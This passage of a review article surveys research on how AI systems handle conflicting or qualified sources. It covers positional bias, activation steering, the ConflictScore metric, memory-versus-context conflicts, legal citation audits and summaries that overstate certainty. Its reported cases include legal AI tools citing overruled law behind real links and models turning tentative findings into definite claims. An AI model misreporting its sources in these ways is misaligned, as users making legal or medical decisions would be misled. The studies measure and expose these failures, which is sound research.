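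The two studies measured different things, so both can be right. Su and colleagues recorded which answer a model chose right after the last passage, while Yang and colleagues measured which passages shaped a written summary. The models also belong to different generations. Neither result supports a general rule such as "put the best source first", and a developer who wants to know how order affects a particular system has to test the same questions with the sources in different orders.

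Yang and colleagues also tried to correct the bias inside the model. As a model reads, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for each passage alone and averaged them to get a neutral centre, $\mu$. They then recorded the activations for all the passages together, $c$, which lay closer to those for the first passage. While the model wrote its reply, they pushed its activations $h$ from $c$ towards $\mu$:

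$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\frac{\mu - c}{\lVert \mu - c \rVert}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Its direction came from a fifth of the data and was tested on the rest. Applied at every word, the push raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 19.5% to 38.7% on temporal conflicts and from 24.8% to 37.0% on inferential ones, and its summaries became more even. The larger GPT-OSS-20B gained ten points on inferential conflicts but only about one on temporal ones, and its granularity summaries became slightly less even. On questions with a correct answer, both models also made somewhat more claims that the passages did not support. The method needs access to a model's activations, so only the developer can use it on a closed model such as GPT-5.

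### Conflicts that models register but do not report

Yang and colleagues tested whether models give one-sided replies because they fail to detect the disagreement. They made a consistent version of each conflicting set of passages, then used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to tell the two versions apart. For most types of conflict, the probes scored above 0.85 in the middle and later layers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activations therefore contained information about the conflict, even though the models' replies often did not reflect it.

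The researchers made many of the consistent versions by deleting passages, so a probe might partly have detected shorter prompts. Prompt length is probably not the whole explanation, because it should also have helped the probe on news articles from AllSides, a site that collects coverage from the American left, centre and right. The probe did little better than chance on those articles, which seldom contradict one another openly and differ mainly in which facts they select and how they present them. A model may therefore have no usable signal for this kind of disagreement, which is also the hardest kind for readers to spot.

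Models can leave even obvious conflicts out of their replies. *Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions about people and things that share a name. Given passages on three men called George Washington, a good answer to "What is George Washington's occupation?" mentions the president, the inventor and the jazz trombonist. Qwen1.5 72B answered 95.9% of such questions correctly when given one passage at a time, but only 28.2% when given them all together, and it often gave one answer without mentioning the others. GPT-3.5 often asked which person the user meant, which is safer but leaves the user to read the passages.

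Qwen's score rose to 66.8% when the prompt included worked examples and a statement that the passages conflicted. Llama 3 70B scored 83.8% without these additions and 86.1% with them. These models are now old, but the results show that a model can fail to report a conflict even when it can read every passage correctly.

### Counting contested claims

Most automatic checks of an AI answer would miss this failure because they treat the documents as one body of evidence and pass any claim that at least one document supports. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking each document separately. A language model first splits the answer into short factual claims. For each claim, it then labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is contested if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

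Two scores summarize the labels, and lower is better for both. The count score (CS-C) is the share of claims that are contested. The ratio score (CS-R) also reflects how the documents divide:

$$\text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|D_i^-|}{|D_i^+| + |D_i^-|}$$

Here $n$ is the number of claims, and $|D_i^+|$ and $|D_i^-|$ are the numbers of documents that support and contradict claim $i$.

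In an example by Liu and colleagues, four of an answer's six claims are contested, and the scores are 0.67 and 0.38. The document counts below are invented, but they produce the same scores.

| Claim | Supporting | Contradicting | Contested? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | No | 0 |
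| 6 | 2 | 0 | No | 0 |

The count score is 4/6, or 0.67. The ratios add up to 2.25, and dividing by six gives 0.375, which rounds to 0.38. A conventional check would give this answer full marks, because every claim has at least one supporting document.

A document counts as support even if it supports only part of a claim, so careful wording can increase a claim's support. If two documents recommend vaccination for everyone and two list exceptions, "everyone should get vaccinated" is contested, but all four support "Vaccination is recommended for most people, with exceptions such as severe allergies."

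The labelling seems dependable. In 93% of 2,293 test cases with known answers, the method correctly classified the claim as contested or uncontested. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of its errors and found that the supposedly correct label was wrong in 28 of them.

The scores are harder to interpret as grades. They treat all documents as equally reliable, so one inaccurate web page can make a true claim contested. The correct answer to the *Prison Break* question, for instance, would get a worse score because one page has the wrong date. The count score also misses claims that every document contradicts, because a claim with no support isn't considered contested. Only the ratio score registers these claims, giving them the maximum of 1.

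Liu and colleagues used the scores to test whether models write more balanced reports when told to. They took 100 topics on which web pages disagree and had three models write a three-paragraph report on each. They used three prompts: one that didn't mention disagreement, one with a brief request for caution and attention to all perspectives, and one with detailed rules about hedging, naming sources and pointing out conflicts.

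| Count score | No instruction | Brief instruction | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The instructions made little difference, and the detailed rules made Qwen3's score worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be how the score counts claims. A report that follows the rules might say "One review found a benefit, but a later trial found none". The scoring splits this sentence into two claims, each contradicted by some document, so reporting the conflict properly can add two contested claims to the count. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the reports became no more balanced or the score didn't reflect an improvement.

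The labels may be more useful as feedback. Liu and colleagues had models answer questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, then showed them the conflicts in their answers and asked them to answer again. Accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 84.85% to 88.96%, while only asking for answers that took account of the evidence raised it to 86.78%. Among the questions with a detected conflict, the feedback corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and made 5 of 171 right answers wrong. One model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. It changed its answer after the feedback because several official-looking pages claimed that chewing was illegal too.

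### When does memory win over documents?

A model's memory can also conflict with the documents it is given. In the study by Su and colleagues, all 12 models followed a passage that contradicted their memory more often than not when it was the only passage provided. When a second passage matched their memory, they mostly kept their original answer.

Models rely more on memory for facts they have learned well. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) wrote false news passages about real events, some from before the models' training data ended and some from after. When asked to use both the passage and its own knowledge, GPT-5.1 repeated the false answer 42.7% of the time for the earlier events and 92.0% for the later ones, which it could not have known. DeepSeek-V3 repeated the false answer 79.9% of the time even for the earlier events.

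Telling models to assess the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or decline made this worse. On the earlier events, GPT-5.1 now repeated the false answer 74.8% of the time, and the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 33.9% to 87.0%. When the passage was true, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer. Further tests suggest that the problem was the instruction to answer from the passage rather than the instruction to check it. A prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check also increased false answers. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge recovered between 82.5% and 98.9% of the lost answers on the earlier events, though it can only recover answers that the model already knows.

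Explicit instructions don't fully control which source a model uses either. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established which answers a model consistently gave from memory, then told it to ignore an attached passage and use only its memory. GPT-5.2 repeated its earlier answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 33.7% when a plausible passage disagreed, and 71.8% when an absurd one did. When told instead to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on ones that matched its memory.

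The wording of the question can affect the answer more than the choice of model. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open-weight models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models generally answered from memory more often. But Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt ended with a plain question, and gave it 95.0% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is". In the Pythia family of models, stating the falsehood twice instead of once raised the share of false answers to between 85% and 97%. A single percentage for how often a model answers from memory therefore means little without the prompt used. The study used bare text without the usual chat format, so the exact figures may not carry over to chatbots.

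Models often start with a firm position on a contested issue and then give it up. Triedman and Shmatikov asked nine models about 107 issues, from vaccine mandates to whether golf is a sport. Without any documents, the models took the same side at least 95% of the time in 38.6% of model-issue pairs. Arguments from authoritative sources shifted the models on many of these issues, though occasionally away from the side the arguments supported. For example, one-sided arguments against banning TikTok made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to favour a ban.

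None of this tells a developer which side a model should trust. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no fixed rule can be best everywhere. They give a system one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and none for declining. If a share $\pi$ of the documents are right, the average score of any fixed rule is

$$S(\pi) = \pi\, S(1) + (1-\pi)\, S(0)$$

where $S(1)$ is its score when the documents are right and $S(0)$ its score when they are wrong. A system that always follows the documents scores $2\pi - 1$. Suppose that the model's memory is right 60% of the time, whatever the documents say. A system that always follows memory then scores 0.2. If 90% of the documents are right, following them scores 0.8 and is clearly better. If only 30% are right, it scores −0.4 and is clearly worse.

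A model can't tell whether its memory or a document is wrong by measuring how strongly they disagree, because the disagreement is equally large in either case. Pham and Tran tested AdaCAD, a method that relies more on the document as the disagreement grows. When Llama 3.1 8B could answer a question correctly from memory but the document was wrong, it gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD and 19.9% of the time without it.

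Their own system has the model write statements from its own knowledge, estimates how likely each one is to be true, and combines these estimates with a chosen value of $\pi$. With the correct value, the system beat the best existing method at every mix of right and wrong documents, by up to 26 points. The advantage disappeared on questions where the model had no relevant knowledge. Outside an experiment, a developer has to estimate $\pi$ by checking a sample of documents, and the estimate for a law firm's own contracts will differ from the one for the open web.

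## When does a genuine source fail to support the answer?

A correct document can still give a user the wrong answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, illustrate this with an appeal deadline. A user has lost a US federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs. The court entered judgment on May 1, 2026, and the user asks whether they have 30 days to appeal.

A search will readily find Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which sets a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil cases. If the system replies "Yes, 30 days" with a working link to the rule, it cites a rule that is in force and reports its deadline correctly. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when the United States or a federal agency is a party, so the user has until the end of June, not the end of May.

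A user who is wrongly given the shorter deadline will still file in time if they hurry, but one who asks on June 10 would conclude that it was too late and give up an appeal with almost three weeks left. The opposite mistake is worse, because someone who has lost to a private company and is told "60 days" could miss the deadline altogether.

### Five conditions for a warranted claim

Taranukhin and Shwartz call a legal claim warranted if the source behind it meets five conditions. Whether the source meets them depends on the claim, the source and the context, which includes the place, the court, the date and the stage of the case. The table applies the conditions to the reply "You have 30 days to appeal", which links to Rule 4(a)(1)(A).

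| Condition | User lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs | User lost to a private company |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Yes | Yes |
| It supports the claim | No, only a narrower claim about ordinary cases | Yes |
| It applies to this case | No | Yes |
| It is current | Yes | Yes |
| It has the status claimed for it (here, a binding rule) | Yes | Yes |

The reply and the link are identical in both columns, so a grader who compares only the reply with its source can't tell the right answer from the wrong one. The grader also has to know who the other party was and that a different rule covers federal agencies. In both cases, the reply passes simpler checks, such as whether the source exists and is on topic.

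The test covers only claims that could change what the user does, such as those about deadlines, rights or which court to use. Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways an answer can fail.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The case, rule or quotation does not exist | The cases that ChatGPT invented and lawyers filed in *Mata v. Avianca* |
| Attribution | A real source does not support the claim | A general page about appeals, cited for a specific deadline |
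| Authority status | A weaker source appears as binding law | A dissenting judge's view, presented as the ruling |
| Jurisdiction | The law comes from the wrong place or court system | A California trial court's order, applied to housing in British Columbia |
| Temporality | The rule is obsolete or not yet in force | A legal test that a later ruling abolished |
| Procedural posture | The answer ignores the stage of the case | A standard for trial courts, applied to an appeal |
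| False-premise compliance | The answer accepts a mistake in the question | Reasons for Justice Ginsburg's dissent in the same-sex marriage case, in which she joined the majority |
| Epistemic overreach | The answer is confident although the law is unsettled or facts are missing | A filing deadline for a tenant who has not said where they live |

Only the first row concerns invented sources. The appeal example fits best under attribution, and one answer can fail in several ways at once.

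A plain count of failures would treat a slip about legal history like a wrong deadline. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore propose giving each claim $c$ a weight $w(c)$ for the harm it could do:

$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{\sum_{c} w(c)\, u(c)}{\sum_{c} w(c)}$$

Here $u(c)$ is 1 if the claim is unsupported, too broad or inapplicable, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an answer makes two minor claims with a weight of 1 each and states a deadline with a weight of 4. If the deadline is the only error, a third of the claims are wrong, but the weighted error is 4/6, or 67%.

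To try out the labels, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six questions and three answers to each: one stating the usual rule, one refusing to help, and one limited to what the sources support. They split the 18 answers into 42 claim-source pairs. All 18 answers passed the checks that the sources exist and are on topic, but the answer stating the usual rule failed the full test on five of the six questions. The pilot shows that people can apply the labels. It does not show how common the failures are, because the researchers wrote the answers by hand to contain them, or whether lawyers working separately would choose the same labels.

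The test also takes a lot of expert time. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 125 to 250 hours for 250 questions, and concede that the test would be harder to justify if its results rarely differed from those of simpler checks.

### Errors of rank and date in commercial tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic audit of commercial legal research tools, found many failures of this kind. Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three RAG products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the field's two dominant companies. They registered the questions publicly in advance so they couldn't pick ones that made the tools look bad. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues counted a reply as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or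 cited a source that did not support it, such as a real case from the wrong jurisdiction.

| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

An incomplete reply refuses to answer or gives no source for its main points. Over 40% of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers were hallucinated, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI. The two look equally safe in the last column only because Ask Practical Law AI left so many questions without a complete answer.

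Several errors concerned which courts can overrule others. Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. The Nebraska court had not mentioned the decision. In another reply, the tool reported a decision by a panel of Ninth Circuit judges that the full court had since overruled.

Other errors involved outdated law. Lexis+ AI described *Arturo D.*, a California decision on vehicle searches, as good law and cited in support *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled it. It also reported that a Missouri law made unauthorized camping on state land a crime, and cited the ruling in which Missouri's Supreme Court had struck that law down. Both citations link to real cases on the right subject, but those cases undermine the answers.

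Checking that every cited case is still valid can miss an outdated rule. In a trial run before the audit, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion with the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool had cited a different case that only described *Casey* and that no court had overturned.

Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law. Magesh and colleagues found several replies that stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. They suspect that the system wrote the text first, then added citations and left out flagged cases. If so, the system kept the error but removed the citation that would have helped a lawyer notice it.

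The tools also attributed positions to the wrong people in a case. A company had announced that it would recognize users' ownership of what they made in the online game *Second Life*, and Westlaw's tool reported this as the court's position.

These errors also occurred on general questions, where the hallucination rate was only slightly lower than on questions about particular places or dates. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a general rule may appear far more often in a model's training data than its exception, so the model may keep to the rule even when the search has found the exception. This would also explain the appeal example.

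A later audit, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), gave better results but left out those companies. Law firms supplied 200 US research questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the replies without knowing who had written them. Three specialist products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, against 69% for practising lawyers working without generative AI. Westlaw and Lexis+ AI were not among the products, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted the absence of the market leaders. Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, so the products in the report may be better than average.

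Each question in the audit told the system which jurisdiction to search, which made one kind of error less likely. Even so, scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not drop. Every participant had trouble with the one question that called for a survey of all 50 states. Companies sell this service, and *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) quotes Westlaw's promise to "compare statutes and regulations from all states with one easy search". One question named the wrong jurisdiction by accident, but three of the four products identified the error and answered under the right law.

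The two audits used different questions and scoring, so the gap between their results does not measure progress. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 had a higher rate than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that such evaluations appear slowly, while the products change quickly. The products lawyers use in late 2026 may therefore be better or worse than these figures suggest.

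### Can models tell when a court has overruled a precedent?

A court overrules a precedent when it declares that judges should no longer follow an earlier decision. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which a majority of the justices explicitly overruled the older case. The researchers gave the models the full text of the newer case, typically about 17,600 words, and set them three tasks.

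| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name every case that this ruling overruled | 71.2% | 73.3% | 33.5% |
| Confirm that it overruled a particular case | 75.4% | 42.4% | 6.4% |
| Reject the claim that the older case overruled the newer one | 100% | 100% | 62.7% |

The third task requires no legal understanding. A court can't overrule a decision that doesn't exist yet, so comparing the years given in the prompt is enough. High scores on this task show that the models could compare two dates when asked directly, but they did not always do so unprompted. For example, a smaller Gemini model named a case from 1925 when asked what a 1914 ruling had overruled.

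The two best models failed differently on the second task. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times and was almost never wrong when it gave a definite answer. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but wrongly denied 55 of the overrulings. A lawyer who sees "unknown" knows to check, whereas a confident denial could lead the lawyer to rely on a precedent that is no longer binding.

Older cases were harder. GPT-5 named the overruled cases correctly 82.5% of the time for rulings since 1954, 53.8% for those from 1882 to 1953, and 35.3% for those before 1882. The last figure is based on only 17 pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to old-fashioned legal language and to training data made up mostly of modern texts.

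The test was easier than real research in one respect, because the models already had the newer case. A lawyer usually starts from the older case and needs to know whether a later court overruled it, which is information the older text can't contain.

A web search doesn't automatically supply the missing case. In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to label everyday statements of law as supported by Supreme Court precedent, refuted by it, or based on a precedent the Court had overruled. The model labeled 60.0% of 500 statements correctly without a search and 57.4% with one. That 13-statement difference is weak evidence that searching does harm, but it gives no sign that searching helps. The model's score for choosing supporting cases also fell slightly with search, partly because the scoring penalized any case outside a fixed list.

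### Rank errors in AI agents

A reply can also reach the right conclusion by misjudging the rank of its sources. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning and tool use of AI agents, which work through a problem in several steps, as well as their final answers. The study ran 18 combinations of models and agent software on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. A second language model compared the record of each agent's work with a checklist that legal experts had verified. One item on the checklist is the hierarchy error, in which an agent confuses the rank, territory or department of legal sources, for example by letting a local regulation override a national statute.

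On questions with a definite answer, an average of 68% of the correct answers included at least one legal error along the way. Even the best combination made an error in 89.0% of its attempts. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because for this set the researchers kept only questions that six other models had failed on every try, and they looked for 27 kinds of error, including the hierarchy error.

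Hierarchy errors often appeared together with confusion between the prevailing view on a legal question and a minority view. Zhou and colleagues measured this with a ratio called lift:

$$\text{lift}(s,t) = \frac{P(s \text{ and } t)}{P(s)\,P(t)}$$

A lift of 1 means that errors $s$ and $t$ occur together as often as chance would predict. The lift for this pair was 7.07. If one error occurred in 4% of attempts and the other in 5%, chance would put both in 0.2% of attempts, and a lift of 7.07 would raise that to 1.4%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that both errors arise because the agents fail to connect the rank of a source with the standing of the view it expresses. Alternatively, some questions may be hard enough to produce both errors.

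### False details in official documents

The sources discussed so far have been accurate. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested what happens when an official-looking text misstates the facts that determine whether a law applies. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of European Union laws in which, for example, one law repeals, corrects or extends the other. Models answered from memory, then with the real laws provided, and then with altered versions. These versions changed effective dates, territorial scope or the relation between provisions, so that the text pointed to a wrong answer without stating it. The prompt allowed models to disregard misleading text.

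For comparison, the researchers did the same with questions in the style of medical licensing exams, altering details such as symptoms, test results and patient history in the background text.

| Accuracy | EU law: memory | Real text | Altered text | Medicine: memory | Helpful text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
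| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |

GPT-OSS 120B answered 62.6% of the legal questions correctly from memory, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, but it abandoned most of those correct answers when given the altered text. Relying on the text was reasonable in one sense, since a careful lawyer would also rely on the effective date printed in a statute. Real laws raised the models' scores and altered ones lowered them because, in both cases, the models largely accepted the text as accurate.

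Molfetta and colleagues conclude that the weakness is worst in law, because medical knowledge rests on stable biological facts while legal validity depends on place, date and rank. Their results only partly support this. The two GPT-OSS models did far better with altered medical texts than with altered laws, but four of the seven models scored lower on the medical texts. Medical advice can also change while human biology stays the same, as it has for vitamin D.

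### Do the five conditions work outside law?

Taranukhin and Shwartz discuss how to adapt their test to other legal systems, but not to other fields. Most of the test carries over easily to medical guidelines. For instance, a reply that recommends the higher vitamin D dose from the 2011 guideline to a healthy 40-year-old fails on support, applicability and currency, and readers can see this without a theory of medical authority.

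Applicability is less clear-cut in medicine, though. Whether the Department of Veterans Affairs is a federal agency has a yes-or-no answer, but a patient may resemble the people in a trial in age and not in kidney function, and how much that difference matters is a clinical judgment. A grader could mark the source as partly applicable, but two doctors might well disagree about which sources deserve that label.

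Status is the hardest condition to transfer from law to medicine. Courts form a hierarchy, but no medical society outranks the others, so the Endocrine Society can't overrule the Central European experts on vitamin D tests. A good new trial can also justify a claim that no guideline yet contains. For medicine, the condition could instead require a reply to report accurately who issued a recommendation, how strong it is and how certain the evidence is. A reply that changed a panel's "we suggest" to "you must" would fail, even if it gave the right dose.

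Company policies are closer to law, because a company can make its own rules. Suppose an employee asks an AI system how much a hotel may cost on a business trip. The staff handbook sets a limit of €120 a night, and a later email from the finance department mentions €150. Both documents are real, on topic and addressed to all staff. The email changed the limit only if the finance department has the power to amend the handbook, and the company may never have written down whether it does. The legal priority rules don't help much, since "later prevails over earlier" assumes that both documents come from someone entitled to make the rule.

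A company's rules may also be subject to higher ones. A shop's returns policy can be current, official and clear, but if a consumer-protection statute gives customers longer to return goods, an answer based only on the policy will give the wrong deadline. A system that searches only the shop's documents would not find the statute.

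## How do a source's qualifications get lost in the answer?

Even when a search returns the right document with its conditions, the model can drop them as it rewrites the text. The table shows four common results. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the first pair of sentences, and *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) provides the next two pairs. The last pair is an invented illustration.

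| Change | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A tentative claim becomes definite | "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" | "The heart is a normal size" |
| A result in one group becomes a general truth | "exposure to disinformation had strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs" | "exposure to climate disinformation significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change" |
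| A past finding moves into the present | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats | Caffeinated coffee "does not significantly increase" early heartbeats |
| A regional rule becomes national | In England, the NHS charges many adults for prescriptions | The NHS charges many adults for prescriptions |

A radiologist writes "top normal" to mean at the upper limit of normal and "appears" to mark an impression, but the plain-language version omits both. In the second row, a statement about the people in an experiment becomes one about people in general. In the third row, the past tense reports what happened in one study, while the present tense implies that the same holds for coffee drinkers today. In the last row, leaving out two words makes the sentence wrong for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, where prescriptions are free.

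Here the model omits from its answer a restriction that is in its context, whereas chunking removed the 2011 vitamin D guideline's heading before the model saw it. A check for contradictions will usually miss this omission, because an overly broad claim seldom contradicts its source outright. *SciZoom* (2026) compared scientific summaries at several lengths and found contradictions between the versions in at most 0.4% of cases for every model.

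### How often does a rewrite change the certainty?

Belem and colleagues call the first kind of change certainty distortion: a shift in how certain a text sounds during a rewrite that should preserve its meaning. If $c(x)$ is the certainty that text $x$ expresses, from 0 to 1, then the shift from an original $x_o$ to a model's version $x_M$ is

$$\delta = c(x_M) - c(x_o)$$

The distortion rate is the share of rewrites in which $\delta$ is not zero, that is, those that sound either more certain or less certain than the original.

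Measuring $c$ directly is difficult. Older classifiers that scored one text at a time gave nearly everything a high score, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts instead. They labeled the texts "Text A" and "Text B", without indicating which was the original, and the model rated the pair on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". The researchers ran each pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the two verdicts favored different texts.

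To check this judge, 129 people rated 240 of the pairs. They often disagreed, with an agreement score of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's verdicts correlated with the average human verdict at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's. The judge therefore matches the consensus better than one more person would, but many readers wouldn't notice some of the shifts it counts. The rate also counts slight and large shifts equally.

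The researchers then had five models rewrite 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from chest X-ray reports. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as if for *The New York Times* and put the X-ray sentences into plain language for patients. The last two columns show how many times certainty rose for each time it fell.

| Distortion rate | Science: paraphrase | Science: news style | X-ray: paraphrase | X-ray: plain language | Rises per fall: science | Rises per fall: X-ray |
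|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise a sentence's certainty as to lower it. This imbalance remained when the researchers compared equal numbers of confident originals and tentative ones, which use hedges such as "may" and "suggests". It therefore can't be explained just by a surplus of tentative originals, which have little room to become more tentative. Among the science sentences, every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50% to 75% of the tentative ones more certain and 20% to 50% of the confident ones less certain.

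Larger models did not solve the problem. In news-style rewriting, the share of rewrites that changed the source's level of certainty fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7, but the full GPT-5.4, at 46.1%, did no better than its nano version. GPT-5.4 also erred mostly in the other direction, lowering certainty in 31.0% of rewrites and raising it in 15.1%. Adding doubt to a firm result also misreports it, so a cautious tone does not prove that a model has represented its source accurately.

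Repeated rewriting can make the loss worse. When models paraphrased their own output five times, most of the change in the science sentences came in the first round. In the X-ray sentences, the change kept growing: Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. Decreases in certainty hardly became more common. X-ray reports contain about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per hundred words as the scientific sentences, so there may have been more left to remove in each round. A hospital that uses a model to summarize a report, and then to turn the summary into a letter, has the report rewritten twice.

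Informal expressions of doubt seem especially easy to lose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined shortened transcripts of Japanese medical YouTube videos. Shortening them mainly removed conversational hedges, while more formal hedges were more likely to remain. An answer that draws on interviews or forum posts may therefore lose more of the speaker's doubt than one that draws on journal articles.

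### How findings become general truths

Peters and Chin-Yee studied the scope of claims rather than their certainty. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, all since superseded, and compared them with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarized. A conclusion counted as broad if it did at least one of three things:

- described a whole category of people or things without a quantity such as "many" or "75%"
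- put the result in the present tense
- recommended an action

The third adds another kind of widening to the four in the first table. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for patients with heart disease, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered".

The next table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, and how many of their summaries did. For the last column, the prompt told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

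| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The paper's headline figure is that the last three models overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. That range comes from subtracting the originals' count of 20 from each of these counts.

The researchers also compared the models with human experts on 100 full medical articles, which the experts had summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread. Suppose 30% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion. Their odds would be 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and multiplying by 4.85 gives 2.08, which corresponds to 68%.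 The models' summaries would then be a little more than twice as likely as the experts' to contain one, which is still a large difference.

AI systems sometimes broaden a source's claims in ways that matter a great deal. In one trial, weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo. It also added the word "safe", although the original conclusion covered only blood sugar and body-mass index.

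Other cases are trivial, such as when DeepSeek wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers where the abstract had "was associated". Few readers would act differently because of that change, but the study counts grammatical forms. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements are often justified. They compared the AI's wording with the original text and did not judge whether the evidence would have supported the wider claim.

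Two later studies cover newer models, though neither repeats the test. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked people and two models which of four wordings best reports a statistically significant result of medium size. Only 6% of people chose the bare statement "XYZ is an effective treatment", while 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare statement 52% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1's choices mostly matched people's. Both models also rated bare scientific claims as more widely applicable and more credible than laypeople did, and laypeople rated them higher than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. ChatGPT-5's preference fits the pattern in the older summaries, though choosing a wording in a survey isn't the same as using it in writing.

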